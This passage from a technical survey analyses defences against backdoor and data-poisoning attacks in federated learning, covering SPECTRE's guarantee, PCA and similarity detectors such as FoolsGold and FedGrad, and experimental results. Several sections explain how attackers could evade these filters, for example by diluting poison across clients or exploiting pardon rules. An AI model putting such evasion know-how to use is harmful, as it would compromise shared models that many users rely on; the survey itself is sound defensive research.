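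In the one-pixel tests where PCA had failed, SPECTRE reduced the ASR to 0.1% or less. But the number of components, $k$, had to be at most 55 for one attack and at least 85 for another. Always using 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average and none in the worst case, so the full method searches for a suitable $k$. In an independent test, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies backdoors hidden in small synthetic training sets, found that SPECTRE separated the poisoned samples on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10.

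### The theorem for clients

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) adapts SPECTRE to federated learning as the filter in a defence called shadow learning. Each client averages the representations of its samples that have the suspected target label and sends this average to the server. The server whitens and scores the averages, then drops the clients with the highest scores. It drops 1.5 times as many clients as it expects to be malicious. With 50 clients in a round, 10 of them malicious, it drops 15, so at least five of the dropped clients are honest.

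They also proved a guarantee, which they describe as the first for defences based on robust covariance estimation. It assumes that honest clients' vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and malicious ones from another with mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$. After whitening, the malicious vectors must have a variance of at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is below 1, so they form a tighter group than the honest ones. The gap between the groups, in honest standard deviations, is

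$$s = \|\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(\mu_p - \mu_c)\|$$

(The paper calls this ρ, and writes α for the malicious client fraction ε.) Theorem 1 states that for any positive whole number $m$ there are constants $c_m$ and $c'_m$ such that, if ε is small enough and

$$s \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi}$$

then the malicious share of the remaining clients is at most $c'_m\varepsilon^m$, with probability 9/10. With $m = 3$ and ε = 10%, that is 0.1% times a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The number of clients in the round must be at least on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$, times logarithmic factors.

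The condition is weaker than the one in Tran and colleagues' lemma in two ways. It compares the gap with the honest spread along the gap's direction, rather than with the largest spread in any direction. As ε falls, the required gap also grows only as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, rather than as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Both improvements depend on the Gaussian assumption, which makes extreme values rare, so a cut-off a few standard deviations out keeps nearly all honest clients.

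The proof first shows that the top eigenvector of the whitened covariance, which is its first principal component, points towards the poison. With enough clients, the robust estimate makes the honest covariance close to the identity matrix $I$, and the covariance of all the whitened vectors is approximately

$$\tilde\Sigma \approx (1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon\tilde\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\Delta\tilde\Delta^\top$$

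The tildes mark whitened quantities, so $\tilde\Delta$ has a length of about $s$. The first term is the same in every direction and favours none of them. The third lies along $\tilde\Delta$ and has size $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2$. Everything else, including the estimation error, is at most of order $\varepsilon(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi)$. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result, limits how far an eigenvector can turn when a matrix changes slightly: the sine of the angle is at most about the size of the disturbance divided by the size of the signal. Here ε cancels from the ratio, which leaves

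$$\sin^2(v, \tilde\Delta) \le c\,\frac{(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi)^2}{s^4}$$

If $s$ is twice as large, the bound on $\sin^2$ falls by a factor of 16.

The second half of the proof counts the malicious clients that pass the filter. Along $v$, honest clients have a standard deviation of about 1, so the cut-off is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. The malicious clients centre on a point at least $s/2$ from the honest mean, with a standard deviation of at most about $\sqrt{\xi}$. The fraction that pass is therefore the tail of a normal distribution beyond

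$$\frac{v^\top\tilde\Delta - c\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\sqrt{\xi}}$$

standard deviations, and this tail shrinks quickly as $s$ grows. The proof covers only scoring by the first component (β = ∞), whereas the experiments used β = 4.

### A case where plain PCA makes things worse

Wang, Hayase and colleagues give an example in which the theorem's condition holds but simpler filters fail. Honest vectors have mean zero and variance σ² in every direction except one, $u$, where the variance is only δσ². All malicious vectors sit at the same point, at a distance $a$ along $u$. The gap is then $s = a/(\sigma\sqrt{\delta})$, which is large when δ is small. (The condition requires $\delta \le a^2/(\sigma^2 c_m^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$. The printed bound leaves out the square on $a$ and the σ².)

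Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, with σ² = 1, δ = 0.01 and $a$ = 1, so that $s$ = 10. Honest clients contribute 0.8 × 0.01 to the variance along $u$ and the attack contributes 0.16, for a total of 0.168. The variance is 0.8 in every direction perpendicular to $u$, so the first principal component is one of those directions, and all 20 malicious clients have a coordinate of zero on it. The filter removes the 30 clients with the most extreme coordinates, all of them honest, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 29% (20 of 70).

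Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all 100 clients doesn't help. That covariance includes the 0.16 from the attack, so after whitening the variance is 1 in every direction, including $u$. PCA then can't distinguish $u$ from any other direction, and in practice picks one more or less at random. In 32 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and $u$ is about 0.18, so the malicious clients again land near the middle and the filter removes mostly honest ones.

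Robust whitening uses a covariance estimate that excludes the attack's contribution. The variance along $u$ is then 0.8 + 0.16 × 100 = 16.8, compared with 0.8 in other directions, so the first principal component is $u$. The filter removes the 20 malicious clients and ten honest ones.

The example is artificial, but non-IID data can produce a similar spread. In the earlier idealised case with ten class gradients at right angles, differences in class mix caused no spread along $b-c$. A server that knew the honest covariance could whiten the nine directions in which they did cause spread, so that only the sampling noise along $b-c$ would obscure the attack.

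### What dilution does to the guarantee

Theorem 1 doesn't mention the poisoned data rate, so what follows is an inference from it. Suppose the vectors are gradients from a single training step. By the mixture formula, the malicious mean lies $\rho(b-c)$ from the honest one, where $c$ is now the average over honest clients. The gap is therefore $s = \rho S$, where $S = \|\Sigma_c^{-1/2}(b-c)\|$ is the gap for clients that train only on poisoned samples. The condition becomes

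$$\rho \ge \frac{c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi}}{S}$$

Below this rate the theorem no longer guarantees anything, although detection may still be possible.

Dilution also weakens the assumption that the malicious clients form a tight group. If they share the same $b$ but have different clean data, their updates still have $(1-\rho)^2$ of the variance of honest updates, so $\xi$ is at least 0.81 when $\rho = 0.1$.

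An attacker benefits from spreading the same amount of poisoned data over more clients. If 20 clients in 100 each poison a tenth of their data, instead of two poisoning all of it, the gap falls tenfold, while the gap that the theorem requires falls by only about a fifth.

The constant $c_m$ is unknown, but an illustrative calculation shows how quickly a filter can become ineffective. Let $b$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let honest updates have variance 0.02 along the attack's direction, so that $S = 10$. Of 100 clients, 20 are malicious and share the same $b$. The server whitens perfectly, knows the attack's direction and removes the 30 clients furthest from the honest mean along that direction.

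| Poisoned data rate ρ | Gap $s$ | Malicious clients removed | Honest clients removed | Malicious share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | nearly 100% | 13% | near 0% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 98% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 79% | 18% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 26% | 16% |

These figures depend heavily on the variance of honest updates along the attack's direction. If that variance is 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the gap at ρ = 0.1 is 6.3 and the filter catches almost every malicious client, even if honest updates vary far more in other directions.

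A real server also has to find the attack's direction, and a round rarely has enough clients for that. With 32 dimensions and ε = 20%, $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ is 128,000 clients, before constants and logarithms. Wang, Hayase and colleagues used 32 dimensions and 50 clients per round, so their theorem doesn't cover their own experiments. A result by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché on large random matrices gives a less strict limit. Even if the server knows the honest covariance exactly, the first component contains information about the attack only when $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of clients. With 50 clients in 32 dimensions, $s$ has to exceed about 2.2. In the example, the first component would be of little use to the server once ρ fell below about 22%.

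### From representations to updates

The covariance formula and the Davis–Kahan step apply to any vectors, including client updates. The Gaussian assumption is harder to justify for updates, because non-IID clients can fall into separate groups. Updates also have far more dimensions, one for every weight in the network. The finite-sample version of the lemma by Tran and colleagues needs fewer samples than Theorem 1 but still requires more points than dimensions. A server can reduce the number of dimensions by first projecting updates onto a few components, but this can remove the signal needed to detect the attack.

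Once the shared model has learned the backdoor, malicious updates start to resemble honest ones, but the representations of poisoned samples stand out because the network has learned to respond to the trigger. Shadow learning therefore computes representations with a model that it deliberately trains on all clients, including malicious ones.

Averaging within one label also reduces the dilution from clean data. In the main handwritten-character experiments of Wang, Hayase and colleagues, each client had about ten images of each of ten classes, and malicious clients had ten additional backdoored images. These made up about 9% of a malicious client's data, but half of the target label's average, because they all carried that label. The backdoor succeeded more often when clients averaged over all their samples instead, especially with non-IID data. An attacker could respond by adding clean images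 of the target class. With 90 clean images and ten backdoored ones, the poisoned share of the label average falls to 10%.

The server has to trust these averages. The threat model of Wang, Hayase and colleagues lets malicious clients choose their data but assumes that they otherwise follow the protocol, perhaps because trusted hardware enforces it. Without such enforcement, a malicious client could train on backdoored images but leave them out of the average it reports. A detector that works on the updates avoids this problem, because the backdoor can reach the shared model only through an update.

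## Experiments with principal-component detectors

Several research groups have applied PCA to the models that clients send back and found that it separates malicious clients from honest ones. Their experiments covered images and text, and attacks by anywhere from one client to a large majority. Nearly all of them kept the poisoned share of each malicious client's data fixed. The one group that varied it ran PCA on the models' responses to input data, so its method needs that data as well as the updates.

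### Label flipping in the output layer

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) tested label flipping, an attack without a trigger. Each malicious client relabels all its images of one class, for example dogs as cats, and otherwise trains normally. With 20% of the clients malicious, the share of dogs that a CIFAR-10 model recognised fell by about 25 percentage points.

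The last layer of a classifier has one output node per class, and the detector uses only the weights in each update that feed the node of the suspected class. The server collects these weights from every client over many rounds, rescales each one to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and plots the first two principal components. If the attacked class is unknown, the server makes one plot per class.

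Fifty clients held IID shares of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The server drew five clients per round for 200 rounds. Each plot pools the updates from round 10 onwards for one dataset and one fraction of malicious clients (2%, 4%, 10% or 20%). In all eight plots, the malicious updates form a visibly separate cluster. The procedure ends with the plot. Tolpegin and colleagues judged the separation by eye and gave no true or false positive rate.

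Pooling many rounds makes the clusters easier to see. At 2%, one client is malicious and takes part in about one round in ten, so its cluster holds around 19 of the 950 updates. A server that filters updates before averaging them has only the five from the current round, at most one of them malicious, and any it has stored from earlier rounds.

The experiments did not vary the share of relabelled images, which was about a tenth of a malicious client's data because there were ten equally common classes. Label flipping is easier to detect than a backdoor, so separation at that share does not show that a backdoor diluted to the same degree would be detected. Honest clients have dog images with the correct label, so their updates keep counteracting the attack, and the relabelled dogs cause large errors round after round. Honest clients' updates do not counteract a backdoor in this way, so its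 errors fade once the shared model has learned it.

### Clustering whole updates

Wang, Zhai and colleagues tested actual triggers and applied PCA to the whole update. In each round of RFLBAT, the server does the following:

1. It computes the first two principal components of the updates, so that each client becomes a point in a plane.
2. For each point, it adds up the distances to all the others. It drops any client whose total is more than ten times the median total.
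3. It sorts the remaining points into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
4. It goes back to the full updates and computes the cosine similarities within each cluster. It averages them for each client and takes the median of these averages. It keeps the cluster with the lowest median and discards the others.
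5. It repeats the distance test within that cluster, with a limit of four times the median instead of ten.
6. It averages the updates that are left.

The first distance test is needed because a single extreme point can distort the K-means clusters. The choice of cluster assumes, as FoolsGold does, that poisoned updates resemble each other more than honest ones do. This choice doesn't require an honest majority, because it doesn't depend on which cluster is larger.

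The tests used 100 clients per round, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were malicious. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten characters from 3,500 writers (FEMNIST) and Amazon food reviews, where the trigger was an out-of-place sentence about the weather and noodles. With 90% malicious clients and IID digits, the attack success rate was about 0.5% under the detector, but close to 100% under FoolsGold, Multi-Krum and two rules that use a multidimensional median. On FEMNIST with half the clients malicious, the detector kept the rate at about 1% whether 50 or 1,600 clients took part. In tests on the digits with the Dirichlet parameter α varied from 0.1 to 2, the detector did worst at 0.1, where updates split into more and smaller clusters and the server keeps only one of them.

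In all of these experiments, Wang, Zhai and colleagues put the trigger in half of every malicious batch. The clear clusters they found with such heavy poisoning are weak evidence that similar clusters would appear if an attacker poisoned only a tenth of the data.

Dilution also makes the server's choice of cluster less reliable, because malicious updates are no longer noticeably more alike than honest ones. At ρ = 0.1, accidental similarities in the clients' data would mostly determine which cluster has the lowest median. The server could then keep a cluster full of malicious clients and discard honest ones.

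Even at ρ = 0.5 the clusters weren't always clear. In one experiment the attacker divided the trigger into four pieces and gave each piece to ten clients, so 40 of the 100 clients were malicious but each group of ten had a different goal. In the plot for the digits, the malicious updates lay very close to honest ones, which were scattered. According to the paper, a few malicious updates probably ended up in the cluster that the server kept. The ASR was still only 0.8% on the digits, 4.1% on the characters and 5.1% on the reviews.

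When the same attackers multiplied their updates by 100, the groups separated completely. The malicious updates were now so far away that the honest ones looked like a single point in the plot. The server could keep all the honest clients, and accuracy on the digits rose from 89.1% to 90.2%. An attacker who amplifies updates to gain influence can thus make detection much easier.

### Amplified updates in fragments

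Amplification also makes it hard to interpret the results of Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*. They split each update into kernels, small grids of weights that each detect a local pattern in an image. In a PCA plot, the kernels from malicious and honest clients formed separate clusters. They used PCA only for this plot and detected the attackers with a different measure.

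The server scores each fragment of a client's update by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean after whitening. It first subtracts the average update, then pools the fragments of all clients from one layer and marks those with the largest distances as outliers. It counts the outliers for each client and drops the clients with the most. Unlike SPECTRE, this method whitens with the ordinary covariance of all the data, which can partly mask a strong attack.

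The server dropped ten of the 50 clients, including all five malicious ones, for a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 11% (5 of 45). For a trigger of bright pixels in a corner of the image, the share of 30 triggered test images that the model misclassified as the attacker intended fell from 83% to zero.

The attackers waited until the shared model had nearly converged, and each then multiplied its update by ten. An honest client that did the same would also stand out, since multiplying by ten would move its update by nine times the update's original length. Scaling also cancels out dilution. At ρ = 0.1, a tenfold multiplication makes the poisoned part of the update as long as it would be in an unscaled update from a client with only poisoned data.

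Mi and colleagues describe the attackers' training data as a mix of contaminated and normal images, but don't report results for different mixes. They did reduce the scaling, and the filter missed some malicious clients only when the scaling was very small. They argue that such attacks are no real threat because the backdoor then hardly works. The smallest total factor they discuss is 5, which means no scaling at all if the five attackers share it equally, since each then has a factor of 1. The study therefore gives the weakest evidence of detection for the attackers that most resemble a client who only poisons data.

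### The last layer and similarity profiles

*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) compared several ways of applying PCA to unscaled attacks. The experiment simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, training ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The CIFAR-10 data were IID, which should make detection easier. Yet when whole updates were reduced to two principal components, those from malicious and honest clients had very similar lengths and directions. The last layer on its own didn't separate the two groups either, but reducing it to two principal components did.

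They explain the advantage of the last layer with a short calculation. For each training image, the gradient for the weights of output node $i$ is proportional to the error

$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.9 for "car" and 0.02 for "plane". With the correct label, the errors are −0.1 at the car node and 0.02 at the plane node. If the attacker adds a trigger and labels the picture "plane", the model still sees mainly a car, and the errors are about 0.9 and −0.98. This reversal directly affects the weights of the two nodes. In earlier layers it mixes with changes to features that all classes use.

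Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect backdoors to be harder to detect than label flipping because clean images in the attacker's data counteract the reversal. In the same example, the average error at the car node over a malicious client's car images is 0.9 if all of them carry the trigger, 0.4 if half do, and zero if a tenth do. For an honest client, the average is −0.1. The difference therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1, in proportion to the poisoned share, as in the mixture formula. Using only the last layer removes a lot of irrelevant variation but does not prevent this dilution.

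Their detector adds another step before PCA. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of last-layer gradients, which gives each client a profile of 20 numbers, one for each client in the round. PCA reduces each profile to two coordinates. The server takes the median of these points as their centre and computes the cosine between each client's point and the centre. It adds up each client's cosines over the rounds, so a client whose profile repeatedly differs from the majority ends up with a lower total.

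Clients whose running totals are in the bottom quarter get zero weight in the average, and the others get more weight the higher their total. With 20 clients, about five have no influence on the model even when nobody is attacking. This fits the assumption that at most 20% of clients, or four of the 20, are malicious, but the method excludes all four attackers only if the profiles reliably rank them in the bottom five.

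For the backdoor, the attackers put a white 3 × 3-pixel square on pictures of cars and labelled them as planes. On IID data with four attackers, Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's method brought the ASR close to that of an unattacked model, while the median, a trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold all failed. On non-IID data with α = 1, the profiles still separated label flippers from honest clients, but backdoor attackers were hard to tell apart from honest clients. Every method did poorly against the backdoor on this data, although Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's lowered the ASR more than the others.

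The experiments used zero, two or four attackers but did not vary ρ. If the attackers put the square on all their cars, about a tenth of an IID client's images carried it. The IID result is then better evidence about dilution than the clusters at ρ = 0.5. It is harder to interpret, though, because such a client has no cars labelled as cars, so its update would differ from an honest one even if the network couldn't detect the white square. An attacker who left some cars unmarked and correctly labelled would reduce the poisoned share and remove this second clue.

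### When the more uniform cluster is suspect

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) combines a last-layer PCA filter with two other defences. The filter reduces the last-layer updates to two components and divides them into two clusters with K-means. Like RFLBAT, it assumes that poisoned updates are more alike than clean ones, so it flags the cluster with the higher average cosine similarity. It also removes updates far from the centre of their cluster.

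In the second defence, the server keeps a running average of each client's updates and flags clients whose current update agrees poorly with it. Attackers in the main experiments behave irregularly because they poison their data only every third round. According to the paper's text, the server drops a client if both checks flag it, but in the printed algorithm one flag is enough. The two-flag rule would wrongly remove far fewer honest clients.

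The last defence is a vote on each weight, similar to the invariant aggregator. The server counts how many of the remaining updates would raise the weight and how many would lower it. If the two counts differ by more than three or four, depending on the setting, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise it moves the weight in the opposite direction, whereas the invariant aggregator would leave it unchanged.

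With 30% of the clients malicious, the complete defence did well:

| Dataset | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, full defence | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52% | 7% | 59.3% | 53.6% |

It is hard to say how much of this comes from PCA. In tests with 10% malicious clients, the vote alone gave an ASR of 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10. The PCA filter alone gave 2.0% and 4.6%, and all three defences together gave 2.3% and 3.2%. Each test set has 1,000 images of the attacked class, so a difference of one percentage point is ten images. The tables for these tests don't include an undefended model at 10%, and an attack by a tenth of the clients in a third of the rounds may have been weak even without a defence.

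The assumption that poisoned updates are uniform can't have helped detection much in that setting. Two of the 20 clients were malicious and ten clients took part in each round, so both attackers were present in only about 24% of rounds. The other rounds had at most one malicious update, so there were no two that could resemble each other. The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 data in these tests were also IID, so honest clients lacked the diverse data that the assumption relies on.

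The defence was weaker when the clients' data differed more. For non-IID data, Tabassum and Wu used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters and skipped the step that removes distant points. With 30% malicious clients, the ASR on Fashion-MNIST rose from 9.1% at α = 1 to 20.1% at α = 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 10.6% to 13.0%, and accuracy at α = 0.5 was only 42.7%.

Tabassum and Wu did not vary ρ, the share of poisoned data, either. Their attackers put a plus sign on every image of one class and changed its label, which poisons about a tenth of the data on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average share is only about 1%, the lowest in any of these studies. But those attackers also amplified their updates and poisoned in every round, which made the attack conspicuous. Tabassum and Wu also tried an attack meant to evade the defence,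 which used random noise, poisoning in every round and several triggers per client, but no additional clean data. Its ASR stayed below 5%.

### Testing how the models behave

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) did vary ρ, and they applied PCA to measurements derived from the responses of neurons inside the network. They argue that an attacker can keep the weights and final predictions inconspicuous, but can't insert a backdoor without changing how some of these neurons respond, even to inputs without the trigger. Finding such changes requires running the models on real data. The server has none, so it sends every returned model to the clients for inspection. Each client inspects the models in a secure enclave, a protected part of its processor from which it cannot copy other clients' models.

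The inspecting client feeds its own images into each model and records the output of every layer. It measures how far these outputs are from those of the shared model, using both cosine and Euclidean distance. It divides each distance by the same distance for its own model, which it knows was trained honestly. A ratio near 1 means the other model changed about as much as the client's own. The client subtracts 1 from each ratio and squares the result while keeping the sign, which makes large differences stand out. Then it averages over the images of each class separately.

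PCA reduces these numbers to one coordinate per model, the first component. Most models are assumed to be honest, so the median coordinate should belong to an honest one. If all the models are honest, the coordinates should be spread similarly above and below the median. The client compares the two sides with several statistical tests and looks for individual outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it divides the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as poisoned, and tests the rest again. The server then combines the clients' votes in a way that limits the influence of dishonest clients.

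In the standard experiment on CIFAR-10, nine of 20 clients were malicious, the clients' data differed strongly, and the poisoned data rate ρ was 10%. The attackers also trained their models to stay close to the shared one. Rieger and colleagues report a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. The result was the same at every ρ from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, and when one group of attackers used 10% and another 30%. Auror, a detector that clusters the parameters of the updates, caught none of the nine attackers in the standard experiment.

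Dilution may have made no difference here partly because the malicious models still learned the backdoor. In all the experiments, each malicious model responded to the trigger every time it was tested before the server averaged the models. The earlier toy model gave a similar result for long local training. A test of what the model has learned can then detect a backdoor that a test of how far its weights have moved misses.

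The experiments don't show where the method would begin to fail. The lowest rate in the results table is 10%, and the scores are perfect in every setting except the first round of training, when the model still has random weights. At 1%, the attackers might fail to learn the backdoor or might learn it with smaller changes to the layers, and the results at 10% and above don't show which would happen.

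The better signal requires clients to have processors with secure enclaves and to be willing to inspect each other's models. A server that receives only updates can't use this method. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average inside an enclave, and a network with many phones would need to choose a subset of clients to do the checking.

### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

For the detectors that do work on updates, most of the studies varied the fraction of malicious clients, ε, and fixed the level of poisoning, ρ. Their experiments therefore mainly measure how many malicious clients a server can tolerate at one level of poisoning. But ρ has a larger effect on the geometry. In the mixture formula, the attack's variance is proportional to ε(1 − ε)ρ², so raising ε from 10% to 50% makes the variance 2.8 times as large, while raising ρ from 10% to 50% makes it 25 times as large.

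The plots are persuasive partly because the researchers know which clients are malicious and colour the points accordingly. A server does not have these labels. Suppose two equally large groups each follow a bell curve, and their centres are two standard deviations apart. Colour makes it plain that one group is to the left of the other, but without it the groups merge into a single hump, and a line halfway between the centres puts 16% of each group on the wrong side. In the earlier example with an honest variance of 0.02, malicious and honest clients are this far apart at ρ = 0.2.

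Malicious and honest updates can overlap in a plot of two principal components even when the updates themselves are separate. Suppose 20 honest clients have IID data, so that their updates differ only by sampling noise spread evenly over millions of weights. The 20 points then vary about equally in 19 directions, and the plot shows roughly a tenth of that variation. A weak attack could lie in the rest. Keeping more components may recover it, but the server must then distinguish components that reflect an attack from those that reflect ordinary differences between clients.

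In the idealised case with ten classes, the choice of ρ can greatly affect whether a plot reveals an attack. An attack by 20% of the clients appears in the first two components only if its variance exceeds the honest variance. At ρ = 0.5, this happens when α is above about 1.3 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues. At ρ = 0.1, α must be above about 56, which means the clients' data are almost alike. For any α between these two values, the same detector would show a separate malicious cluster if half the data were poisoned, but no sign of the attack if a tenth were.

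## Experiments with gradient-similarity detectors

Similarity detectors compare client updates with one another, usually by cosine similarity, without first computing principal components. Some penalise updates that agree closely and others remove outliers, so the two designs can flag entirely different clients in the same round.

### Two rules and five clients

In the earlier model with two weights, suppose five clients have arrows of equal length. Clients A, B and C are honest but hold very different data. D and E are malicious and train only on poisoned samples. The similarity rule weights each client by 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any other client. The outlier rule keeps the tightest group of three clients, the smallest possible majority, and drops the other two.

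| Client | Direction | Highest cosine with another client | Weight under the similarity rule | Outlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0° | 0 | 1 | drops |
| B (honest) | 90° | 0 | 1 | drops |
| C (honest) | 180° | 0.34 | 0.66 | keeps |
| D (malicious) | 250° | 0.998 | 0.002 | keeps |
| E (malicious) | 254° | 0.998 | 0.002 | keeps |

The similarity rule gets this round right, but the outlier rule drops two honest clients, which raises the malicious clients' share of the average from 40% to 67%.

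The result reverses when honest clients hold similar data. With four honest clients at 0°, 4°, 8° and 12° and a single attacker at 70°, the similarity rule reduces the weights of all four honest clients to nearly zero and leaves the attacker with a weight of 0.47. The outlier rule drops the attacker, but also drops one honest client because it keeps only a group of three.

Diluting the poisoned data with clean data makes both rules unreliable. If 90% of D's training data in the table's example is clean data like A's, and 90% of E's is clean data like B's, D's arrow points to −6° and E's to 92°. Each malicious client now closely matches an honest one, so the similarity rule gives A, B, D and E almost no weight, and the shared model learns almost entirely from C. The outlier rule keeps B, C and E. It drops D, but only because of where the honest clients happen to lie.

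### FoolsGold

FoolsGold, the defence by Fung and colleagues against attackers with many fake accounts, compares clients' whole histories rather than single rounds. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far and compares the totals:

$$H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}, \qquad s_{ij} = \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

These similarities determine each client's learning rate, and the server doesn't need to guess how many clients are malicious.

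Adding up a client's updates over many rounds removes much of the noise from training on small random batches. For example, if each malicious update is a shared push of length 1 plus noise of length 3 in a new random direction each round, the summed updates of two malicious clients have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1 after one round, 0.53 after ten and 0.92 after a hundred.

Accumulation doesn't undo dilution, though, because any difference between the attackers' clean data also builds up from round to round. In the earlier case where all the clean gradients are at right angles, two malicious clients with ρ = 0.1 have an underlying similarity of about 0.01, and accumulating over more rounds doesn't raise it.

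In the original tests, FoolsGold worked against label flipping and backdoors on handwritten digits, photographs of faces, network-intrusion records and Amazon reviews. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found it much more resistant than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with LeNet-5, a small network, but pointed to its computing and memory demands. The number of client pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of clients, and the server has to store a running total of each client's updates. With 1,000 clients there are 499,500 pairs, and for a network of 11 million weights the totals take up 44 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

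FoolsGold looks for clients that send similar updates, so an attacker working alone should escape it. Li and Dai tested this in *BackdoorIndicator*, which proposes a rival defence. They used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and strongly non-IID data (α = 0.2), and counted a client as flagged if FoolsGold gave it a weight below 0.5.

| Attackers among ten clients | Trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, FoolsGold |
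|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch of pixels | 71.2% | 51.7% | 78.3% | 44.9% |
| 1 | Faint noise over the image | 28.4% | 47.7% | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| 1 | Edge-case images | 23.6% | 46.1% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| 2 | Patch of pixels | 99.7% | 42.5% | 88.4% | 8.5% |
| 4 | Patch of pixels | 100% | 36.1% | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| 6 | Patch of pixels | 100% | 30.3% | 91.3% | 9.5% |

With two or more attackers, FoolsGold caught practically every malicious update, even when attackers were most of the clients in the round. Against a lone attacker using faint noise or edge-case images, it flagged honest clients more often than the malicious one. It caught a lone attacker using a patch fairly often, but it also flagged more than half of the honest updates. On CIFAR-100, it flagged no clients when a lone attacker used the patch.

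FoolsGold's high false positive rates are a problem even where it succeeds. The variety of the data in these tests was close to ideal for FoolsGold, yet it still gave a low weight to between 30% and 43% of honest updates when several clients attacked.

### FedGrad

*FedGrad* looks for agreement only in the last layer, where a few numbers can summarise a client's labels. For one training image, the gradient for the weight that connects feature $c$ to output node $r$ is proportional to $(p_r - y_r)R_c$. Here $p_r - y_r$ is the error at the node, as in the calculation by Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, and $R_c$ is the strength of the feature. The server adds these up for each class:

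$$\mu_r = (p_r - y_r)\sum_c R_c$$

With ten classes, this gives ten sums for the weights, and the bias gradients add ten more numbers. (The paper's formula for the biases gives zero for every class except the labelled one. That must be a slip, since the errors over all classes add up to zero.)

A client has a negative sum at the plane node if its data contains many planes or if it labels triggered cars as planes, because training pushes that output up in both cases. In the earlier example, each triggered car has an error of −0.98 at the plane node, which averages to −0.49 over all the client's images at ρ = 50% and −0.098 at ρ = 10%. Early in training, when the model gives planes a probability of only 0.5, an honest client's planes contribute −0.10 if they make up 20% of its data, almost the same as the poison at ρ = 10%.

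The paper acknowledges that non-IID data make the comparison harder, but argues that attackers typically use a large poisoned data rate, which makes their class sums resemble each other while honest clients' sums vary. In its main tests, which used edge-case attacks, this rate (ρ) was 33% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The rates were lower in the trigger-based tests, but in most of these the attackers also multiplied their updates by 20 or 100.

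FedGrad has two filters. The first, the soft filter, scores each client by

$$s_i = \cos(W_i - \bar W,\; \bar g)$$

where $W_i$ holds the client's last-layer weights, $\bar W$ is the average over clients and $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over rounds. It flags every client whose score exceeds 0.5 or the median, whichever is lower. Since the cut-off never lies above the median, the soft filter flags about half the clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

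FedGrad's second filter, the hard filter, starts after some rounds, when honest models have become more alike. It uses the class sums to compute each client's similarity to every other client, then splits the clients into two clusters by running K-means on these similarity profiles. The server trusts the cluster that contains the client closest to its nearest neighbours. FedGrad therefore first assumes that malicious clients are suspiciously alike, and later adds the opposite assumption, that honest clients form the tighter group.

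The server then clears some of the flagged clients based on their past results. Each round adds 0.25 to a client's record if a filter flagged it and 1 if not, and the server clears any client whose average exceeds 0.75, which means any client flagged in less than a third of its rounds. An attacker who poisons only one round in four could exploit this rule if the filters flag the attacker only in those rounds.

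In a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients per round and 25% of all clients malicious, the filters did much better together than separately:

| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
| Hard | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
| Both | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Both, with pardons | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

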